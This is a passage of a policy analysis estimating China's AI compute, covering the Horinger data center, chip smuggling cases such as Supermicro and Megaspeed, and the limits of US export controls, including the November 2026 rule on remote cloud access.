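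The size of individual clusters is easier to check. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses commercial satellite images to estimate how much power the computers at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia could use. The estimate is based on how much heat the cooling units on and around each building could remove. The paper excludes one zone with too little cooling for AI chips and identifies four suitable buildings in the other two, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Signs such as moving fans and water vapor suggested that three of the four were operating.

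Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month delay between sale and use, to infer which chips were in the buildings. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each worth 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

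The table below applies the earlier conversion to these estimates. It assumes that Chinese chips also run at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Training run (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | H100s for a 100-day run | Share of a national stock of 2 million | Time at Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Limit in the draft treaty | 290 | 0.01% | 9 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Legal threshold that Anthropic recommends | 2,900 | 0.1% | 4 days |
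| 10<sup>26</sup> | Upper bound for most 2026 Claude models | 29,000 | 1.4% | 36 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Somewhat below Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model | 290,000 | 14% | 1 year |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | Ten times larger again | 2.9 million | 145% | 10 years |

If the danger threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or less, China can already reach it at a single site. This holds across most of the uncertainty in the estimates. At the low end of Cottier and Bye's range, Horinger would need 80 days for a run of that size, or a little over five months if its chips also ran at half the assumed efficiency. Around 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, whether China can reach the threshold depends on how well it can combine its chips. At 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a training run would occupy all of them for several months.

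### Why a national total is not one training run

In theory, 2 million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of about 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days. No Chinese developer could come close to a run of that size today, because the chips are split among many owners and most are used for other work. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all bought Nvidia chips for their own businesses, and even Horinger holds only about 11 percent of the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei has sold.

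American developers also divide their compute among different uses, but on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all of China's, and concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The other half went to both research and training, so even a very large developer uses only part of its compute to train any one model.

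For a determined government, technical obstacles matter more than who owns the chips. In a normal training run, each chip processes a share of the data, and all the chips combine their results before the next step, so the faster chips must wait for the slowest. A cluster that mixes Ascends with several generations of Nvidia chips therefore wastes much of the faster chips' capacity. It also needs software that can divide the work among incompatible machines. RAND notes that Nvidia's software and networking, which keep very large clusters working together, had no Chinese equal in 2025.

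Training is also harder when the chips are in different cities, because they must share links much slower than those within one building. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site take many training steps before it shares its results, but this makes training less efficient. CSIS cites reports that Chinese developers already train models across several data centers, but thinks that doing so on a large scale would take a breakthrough in training methods.

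Electricity limits how much compute fits at one site. Going by its figures, Horinger needs roughly twice as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's data centers. China has abundant energy, so power is unlikely to limit its total compute, but a single site using Horinger's chips would need perhaps 700 megawatts to finish a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days.

A state that treated the matter as an emergency could overcome many of these obstacles. It could order companies to lend their best clusters, send all new chips to one place, or move existing servers. If only a fifth of the chips are in use at a given moment, as ChinaTalk assumes, the state could also draw on many idle ones, although some of those are probably in small or badly connected data centers.

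If the Chinese state gathered a quarter of a stock of 2 million chips into clusters that worked well together, it could complete about 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days, or 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> in a year. Pooling would therefore put a threshold of a few times 10<sup>27</sup> within reach years earlier, but it isn't needed for a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, which one site can already reach.

The final training run uses only part of the computing power a developer needs, because the developer first has to run many experiments to find out what works. The need for these experiments strengthens export controls if China has to discover the methods for a dangerous model itself, but strengthens them much less if others have already published those methods.

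### Critical mass

CSIS made the best-known argument that a national shortage of compute would not stop China. It compares AI with nuclear deterrence, which requires enough weapons to deter a rival but not as many as the rival has. CSIS calls the AI equivalent "critical mass", meaning enough chips in one laboratory to train a frontier model, and expects the state to help assemble them.

In 2022 China's government launched the National Unified Computing Power Network to pool computing power and share it around the country, much as a grid shares electricity. The target was 300 exaflops by 2025 (one exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second), with 60 percent of it at national hubs. CSIS counts each H100 as 4 petaflops, so the whole target equals only 75,000 H100s. CSIS suspects that China may have deliberately published a goal too low to cause alarm, and that it could hide large clusters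 at sites that already use a lot of power, such as aluminum smelters. The United States might then discover a major advance one or two years late.

CSIS also gives the main objection to its own argument. GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train, and a mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips might be enough for a few generations after it, but not once the minimum reaches the millions that CSIS projects for 2030. RAND made the same point by estimating that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might require 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, with more power and more difficult engineering.

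Events since then support both halves of the argument. Horinger has about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation, so China has built one of the 100,000-chip clusters that CSIS thought possible. Meanwhile, Colossus 2 has grown to more than a million H100-equivalents.

But the reply holds only if the frontier keeps rising, and a halt would stop that. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the reply further, since several models at or near the 2026 frontier took less computing power than 29,000 H100s provide in 100 days. GPT-4 needed about as many chips, though OpenAI's were slower than H100s. Clusters have grown enormously, but developers have used much of the added capacity to run experiments and serve customers.

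Export controls can keep China below dangerous capability only if a dangerous model requires a much larger training run than the models of 2026. If the threshold were 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, China would lack the compute to reach it for some time, particularly since Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. But people who want a halt urgently tend to believe that the models of 2026 are not far below the danger threshold.

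### Running a finished model

Running a trained model can take far fewer chips than training it did. A developer trains a large model on perhaps 20 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and each token takes about six operations per active parameter. Running the model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, so an exchange of 10,000 tokens takes about six billion times fewer operations than training did.

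In practice, memory sets the minimum number of chips needed to run a model. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 chips. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be enough, and that is the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The 29,000 chips that trained such a model in 100 days could then run about 1,800 copies of it, each handling many requests at once.

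An attacker may need only a few copies of a model for hacking. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy in about five hours. Automating AI research, by contrast, would take thousands of copies working for months, plus compute for their experiments. A chip shortage would therefore limit how quickly China could automate research, even after it had a suitable model. The shortage would not prevent small, secret projects from using the model, and China has enough chips for a great many of them.

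### Chips that are already in China

If a company ships controlled chips without a license, the US government can fine it, prosecute its managers and cut the buyer off from future supplies. But the government cannot recall the chips or switch them off remotely. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no remote off switch.

The United States can make China's existing stock of chips less useful over time by refusing spare parts, repairs and software updates, although Chinese engineers can repair servers and write their own software. Chips also fail, so the stock will shrink unless China replaces them. A halt might have to last for many years, but most of the chips would keep working through the first few, when China would have the best chance of using them before the United States noticed.

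Barnett thinks that tracking the production of new chips is much easier than finding chips already sold, and that once hardware has spread widely, this might be effectively irreversible. Governments that expect a ban may also stockpile chips beforehand. A public debate in Washington about a halt would give China a reason to buy as many chips as it could while sales remained legal.

This makes the timing of the controls as important as their strictness. An H200, which American companies may now sell to China with a license, has the same peak computing speed as an H100. If China bought 290,000 of them before sales stopped, it could put them in one cluster and complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP every 100 days for as long as the chips lasted.

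## Chips smuggled into China

By Epoch AI's median estimate, about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 had arrived in violation of American export controls. Most of it probably got there by diversion, in which a company outside China buys chips in a sale that looks lawful and then sends them to a prohibited user. In October 2023, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the smuggling as limited and warned that it might grow. By March 2026, American prosecutors were alleging a single scheme worth $2.5 billion.

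### How diversion works

That scheme is the best-documented example, although the account consists of allegations that no jury has yet heard. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. They did not name the company, which Epoch AI and others identify as Supermicro.

Diversion starts with a sale to a permitted buyer. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants used a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed it would use them itself. Sellers are supposed to catch this by checking who owns a customer and whether the order suits its business. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, however, that Nvidia and the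 server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it intends to divert them. A seller must ask questions when it sees warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Even so, a prosecutor has to show what the seller knew, and a seller that investigates thoroughly may lose the sale.

The order then goes to a server maker. Nvidia sells some chips directly to customers, but many pass through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers, so Nvidia often has no contact with the final buyer. The server maker's compliance staff are the next check. In the Supermicro case, two of the people accused of arranging the orders worked for the server maker. Prosecutors say these two and the buyer's executives gave the compliance staff false records.

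Next, the servers enter a third country. The alleged scheme often sent them from the United States to Taiwan and on to Southeast Asia, where customs officers had little reason to stop them. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law (Fortune, 2025). Singapore opened a fraud investigation into servers that had gone on to Malaysia, but in March 2025 a Singaporean minister could not say for certain whether they had stayed there (Fortune, 2025). American law also covers foreign resellers, but investigators need foreign governments to give them access to company records and to extradite suspects. Since November 2026 exporters have needed a license to ship AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, which gives American officials a chance to examine the buyer first.

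The smugglers then have to hide that the servers have left. Prosecutors say that a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes, and that the defendants filled a rented warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked real but did not work. The manufacturer audited the stock in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald report that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors check visitors' credentials and test whether the machines run.

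Once the chips reach China, sellers face little risk, because selling them there is legal. Reporters from two American newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, one of whom said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Some buyers are public institutions. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. The chips were often hard to spot because they were listed in large contracts with many other products. One state institute bought four A100s, a model banned since 2022, from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. A longer C4ADS analysis (2026) found that most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. It also traced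 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These quantities are tiny, but C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the records.

Few of the larger allegations have been through a court. One exception is the Hao Global case, where a plea deal supports a figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In another case, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and send them through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN, in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that its checks had worked because the would-be smugglers got no chips from Nvidia. That may well be true, but we can't tell from this case how many other buyers passed the same checks.

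### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, has done more than any other company to put smuggling on the political agenda. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) gives a timeline based partly on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States extended its chip controls to Chinese companies abroad, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, then an executive there, to a newly created Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

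Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience running data centers. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. But Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, committed to becoming its main customer, and lenders and investors provided billions of dollars. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 140 times its assets two years earlier. Suppliers shipped the chips without a license because Megaspeed was a Singapore company on paper.

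The imports contained at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some may have been in storage. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office refers to a Malaysian data center where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. The letter also describes near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore. American and Singaporean authorities have both investigated the company, Tom's Hardware reported.

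Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Refusing to supply a suspicious buyer has little effect if a company's other customers can still supply that buyer.

On December 1, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House investigators in writing that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not sent any chips on to China. In his statement for the Senate Banking Committee two days later, he made a narrower claim: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that the second version describes only what Huang believed at the time, so proof of diversion would not contradict it.

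At the December 3 hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling Nvidia chips and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). He had probably become aware of possible smuggling into China around 2025. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and, in McGuire's account, got only evasive answers. They also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Liability depends on knowledge, so what officials had told Nvidia may matter a great deal. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show this (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

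On December 8 prosecutors added Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. They charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, with financing and coordinating orders for Megaspeed and for customers in China, and with using other companies to hide who the servers were for. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao is a fugitive. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

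No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips. The suspicion comes from reports about the timing of its ownership change, the scale of its purchases and the chips missing from its inventory. Even if no chips were diverted, the sales themselves may have been a violation. If Megaspeed was secretly a Chinese company, the sales needed licenses, including for the 86,000 chips that stayed where they were supposed to be.

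### Chinese-owned buyers inside the United States

Megaspeed's main supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Selling chips to an overseas company with a Chinese parent requires a license, but a sale within the United States is not an export. Nvidia's customers could sell chips to Aivres without a license, and Aivres could ship the finished servers to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had no Chinese parent on paper.

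Each of these sales could look lawful by itself, even if a Chinese company ended up controlling the chips. The November 2026 rule makes the second one harder, because shipments to Singapore now need a license. McGuire still describes the first as an open loophole, but it should be easier to close than most, because American courts have jurisdiction over both the seller and the buyer. Chips that a Chinese-owned company keeps in an American data center are also a smaller problem for a halt, because the government could seize them.

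### How many chips

Researchers estimate the number of smuggled chips from known cases, because nobody counts the chips as they arrive. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist (CNAS, 2025) published a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They multiplied a likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10 percent of the training compute that China acquired that year. ChinaTalk extended this work to 2025 and estimated a two-year total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million.

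Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts with public allegations about chips that left the lawful supply chain, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adjusts this down for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second method, like CNAS's, uses the number of sellers in China and the volume each handles, and gives 700,000. Combining the two gives the central estimate of 660,000.

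The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The method also depends on two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. If huge schemes are easier to detect than small ones, scaling up from them overstates the undetected smuggling. Epoch AI counted the two cases separately because Megaspeed seemed to have other suppliers. However, the December charges connect Megaspeed to Supermicro's servers, so some chips may have been counted twice.

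Trade statistics suggest the figure is still large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought servers with about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 through Malaysia alone. Customs figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as how each country classifies a product or records goods in transit, but this gap is more than five times the exports Malaysia recorded.

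In 100 days of training, 660,000 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That is enough for 23 simultaneous runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the upper bound for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Epoch AI's 90 percent range runs from 290,000 H100s, enough for 10 such runs, to 1.6 million, enough for 55. Many of these chips are in small lots with different owners, so not all of them could train models this way.

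But one large diversion could be enough. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of Supermicro's servers reached China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. At the scheme's average price, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, the number needed for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

### Checking where chips are

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways of verifying exports that governments could introduce within about a year. They rate document checks as the least effective way to verify location, because smugglers can forge them. In-person inspections are highly effective but expensive, and the dummy servers show how smugglers might fool a careless inspector. Remote video is cheaper, but smugglers could stage the scene or generate it with AI. A more unusual option is to ask a customer to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which is difficult if the chips are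 in another country.

The most promising method for routine use is to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply that another chip cannot forge, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 25 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be congested.

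The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department six months to implement this requirement and would make sellers report any diversion they learned about. Avellar and Grunewald think the necessary technology largely exists already and that the checks would be fairly cheap.

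Location checks do not work while a chip is in a box or a warehouse, which is when the Supermicro servers allegedly disappeared. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline permanently, since training does not require an outside connection. Officials would then know only that the chip had failed to report. They could stop further sales to the buyer, but the chip would still work. Location checks would therefore limit each shell company to whatever it could buy before its first chips were due to report. This would help much only if sellers kept a new customer's first orders small, since a shell company that could buy $510 million of servers in three weeks might need only one order.

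Checks also need people to follow them up. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Bureau of Industry and Security as underfunded and reliant on outdated technology. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme. Avellar and Grunewald do not think this would be enough. Inspectors often lack even a list of the chips that should be at a site, because most buyers do not have to keep one.

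Avellar and Grunewald therefore want private companies to do much of the enforcement work, including independent auditors accredited by the bureau, though no accreditation system exists yet. McGuire takes the Megaspeed hearings as a warning against outsourcing enforcement to private companies. The two positions are compatible if the auditors do not depend on chip sales for their income, as Nvidia and the server makers do.

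### How much smuggling a ceiling could tolerate

The United States could plausibly cut smuggling to a small fraction of its present level. Very few companies make the chips, and two alleged networks account for most of the known diversion. A shell company that buys billions of dollars of hardware needs lenders, warehouses and a large customer, all of which investigators can find. Until recently the government made little effort to stop smuggling. It required no license for sales to Singapore or Malaysia and did not make buyers show that they still had their chips. Licenses, location checks and a few long prison sentences could make large schemes much riskier.

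A halt would increase the incentive to smuggle chips. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months after Washington restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025. A halt would probably end lawful sales altogether and make each smuggled chip more valuable. The Chinese government might also organize the smuggling itself, with better forgeries and no need to make a profit.

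Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is about 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The table shows how long it would take to smuggle enough chips for a 100-day training run at that rate, and at lower rates if enforcement succeeded. The calculation leaves out chips that China already has or makes itself.

| Reduction from the 2025 rate | H100-equivalents a year | Time to collect enough for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | For 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | For 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
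|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480,000 | 2 days | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| 90% | 48,000 | 3 weeks | 7 months | 6 years |
| 99% | 4,800 | 7 months | 6 years | 60 years |

If a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, cutting smuggling by 90 percent delays China by a few months. A 99 percent cut keeps China below that level for only about six years, and hardly any illicit trade in valuable goods has shrunk that much. At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold that Anthropic recommends for regulation, a 99 percent cut keeps China below it for seven months. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, no more than 290 chips could be smuggled in total, about as many as some Chinese companies were ordering at once in 2024.

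These figures are also generous, because they assume that China starts with no chips. It already has about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than any run in the table needs. If the threshold is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or less, stopping all smuggling would come too late unless China could not bring its chips together.

Stopping smuggling would matter much more at a higher threshold. A 100-day run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP takes 2.9 million H100s, about 900,000 more than China has. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would fill that gap in less than two years, but if smuggling were cut by 90 percent, it would take nearly 19. China could also use fewer chips by training for longer, so even at this threshold the crackdown would have to start well before the halt.

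## Chips rented outside China

A Chinese company can train a model on chips that never enter China. It can, for example, rent them in a Malaysian data center, send its training data over the internet, manage the run from Beijing and download the finished weights. Downloading a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours at one gigabit a second. Until November 2026, American rules allowed all of this.

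### Why the controls missed it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built its controls around goods that move from one place or user to another. In 2009 it concluded that its regulations did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centers could therefore let customers use chips remotely from countries to which shipping the same chips would have required a license.

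A company with a Chinese parent needed a license to buy the chips anywhere, so Chinese companies without one had to rent them. Operators without Chinese owners bought Nvidia chips in permitted countries and sold access to them. TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had moved training to data centers abroad under such arrangements. An executive at a Singapore data center company called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware and obey the rules.

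The Biden administration also tried to control the finished model. Its AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), included a license requirement for model weights. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), some cloud providers would have had to ask whether a customer intended to export the model it was training, or risk sharing responsibility for a violation. The November 2026 rule removed the control on weights. It restricts Chinese companies' access to chips abroad but does not stop them from bringing home a model they have trained there.

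### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips China rents through the cloud, because cloud providers do not publish one. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because American cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and outsiders cannot see who rents them.

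A more specific estimate from the Institute for Progress put rented chips abroad at 23 percent of China's total compute in 2026, possibly rising to 32 percent by 2027, as the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) reports in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*. If China has about 2 million H100-equivalents at home, a 23 percent share would mean roughly another 600,000 abroad, which is near the bottom of the range in the May post.

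Rented chips also help to reconcile two estimates of China's compute. ChinaTalk settled on about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its supply-side count was nearly the same and includes chips that China can use remotely. Subtracting 23 percent for those chips leaves about 2.2 million inside China, close to the 2 million implied by Epoch AI's work on smuggling. The ownership figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* exclude chips rented abroad.

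About two-thirds of the overseas demand is in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the data center capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The figure would be 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. Both percentages describe data centers in general, so they are weak evidence of the number of AI chips. But they are consistent with a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Parekh (2026) summarized in *AI*. It found that huge Malaysian data centers had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. ByteDance also has data centers in Finland, and the new rule has put some Japanese deals under review.

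Chinese companies use the chips they rent outside China mainly for training, according to Garcia Herrero. Renting also gives them chips they would struggle to get in large numbers at home. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* describes negotiations to rent Nvidia's newest systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

Washington began to treat renting as urgent after July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the newest American models on benchmarks. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of also using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The accusation does not establish how much of Kimi K3's training ran on rented chips. Days later, BIS enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips,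 even though renting was still legal (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). By November, Chinese companies were hurrying to sign rental deals before the rules changed (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026).

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on November 19. It leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place and regulates the chips that supply the service. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who ships or transfers advanced AI chips to a data center abroad needs a license if they know that:

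- the data center will give a customer access to the chips, directly or through an intermediary;
- the customer, or the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong;
- the amount of computing power is "significant", which means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

Under the ownership test, ByteDance can't avoid the rule just by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The limit applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. So an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one large cluster among neighboring buildings.

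The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data center in Japan bought its chips for local customers and later rents a significant amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though no chip has moved. The data center then needs a license. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Those that keep serving these customers without a license "face future export restrictions".

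BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that a user sees. It considers these less of a threat to national security. It will review other applications case by case, so the rule does not ban large rentals outright.

A separate provision requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The requirement applies whatever the seller knows about the data center's future tenants, so officials can question a buyer before the chips arrive. For chips sent to Finland or Japan, officials have to rely more on sellers and operators to identify a Chinese tenant.

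### What a customer can do below the limit

Based on the speed listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a limit of 12,000,000 allows about 760 H100s. The limit would allow fewer chips if they were more powerful, but the total computing power would be similar.

At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days. That is less than 3 percent of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the upper bound for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so a customer with one such cluster could not train a comparable model from scratch in a reasonable time. But the customer could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 39 days, and in a year could reach nearly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold Anthropic recommends for regulation.

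Small clusters are more useful for running existing models. A cluster of 760 H100s could run 47 copies of a large model at 16 chips per copy, which is plenty for hacking but not for a large program of automated AI research.

A customer could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. Four such clusters would provide 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, and 38 would provide 10<sup>26</sup>. Slow links between cities would make it hard to use the clusters for a single training run. Connecting them well enough to do so might also make them "linked data centers" that together exceed the limit.

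Other work is much easier to divide. Researchers can run different experiments in different places, and a developer can generate training data on many small clusters before sending it to a large one. In post-training, a model often attempts thousands of problems separately, and the developer uses the best attempts to improve it. Chinese companies could do much of this abroad and save their best clusters at home for the final training run.

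Small companies could operate the thirty-eight clusters. At the average price in the alleged Supermicro scheme, servers with the power of 760 H100s cost about $13 million, which many such companies could afford. BIS would have to do a great deal of work to check all of their tenants.

### How a large cluster could escape the rule

The rule is most likely to work against big, well-known arrangements. A data center with 29,000 H100s for ByteDance needs a large power supply, hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in financing, and a named tenant that its lenders trust. The first effects appeared quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks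 had put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

Hidden ownership is harder to deal with. A Chinese company could rent through a firm whose registered owners live in Singapore, and that firm could rent from a reseller instead of the data center. BIS requires operators to investigate indirect ownership and control, but they may have little evidence beyond the documents the customer supplies. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) extends the suspicions about Megaspeed to selling remote access to Chinese companies. These suspicions show how much can depend on who really owns an intermediary.

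Some operators will prefer not to ask who is renting their chips. As with smuggling, prosecutors have to show what a company knew, and they need a foreign government's help to do so. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. It can also cut an operator off from new chips, which is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand but a much weaker one to a company that has all the chips it needs. The threat would be weaker still if a halt stopped most sales of new AI chips anyway.

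The exception for recommender systems creates another detection problem, because ByteDance can use the same kind of chip to recommend videos or to train a language model. Switching a large cluster to language models would require a license, but to detect the switch, inspectors would have to know what software the cluster was running, which they could not learn by counting chips.

Data centers inside the United States are a more surprising gap. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build them and use them from abroad, since the chips never leave the country. The same reasoning seems to let Chinese companies rent chips from American operators in the United States. Congress could close this gap more easily than the others, as it could the one for chip sales to Chinese-owned companies in the United States.

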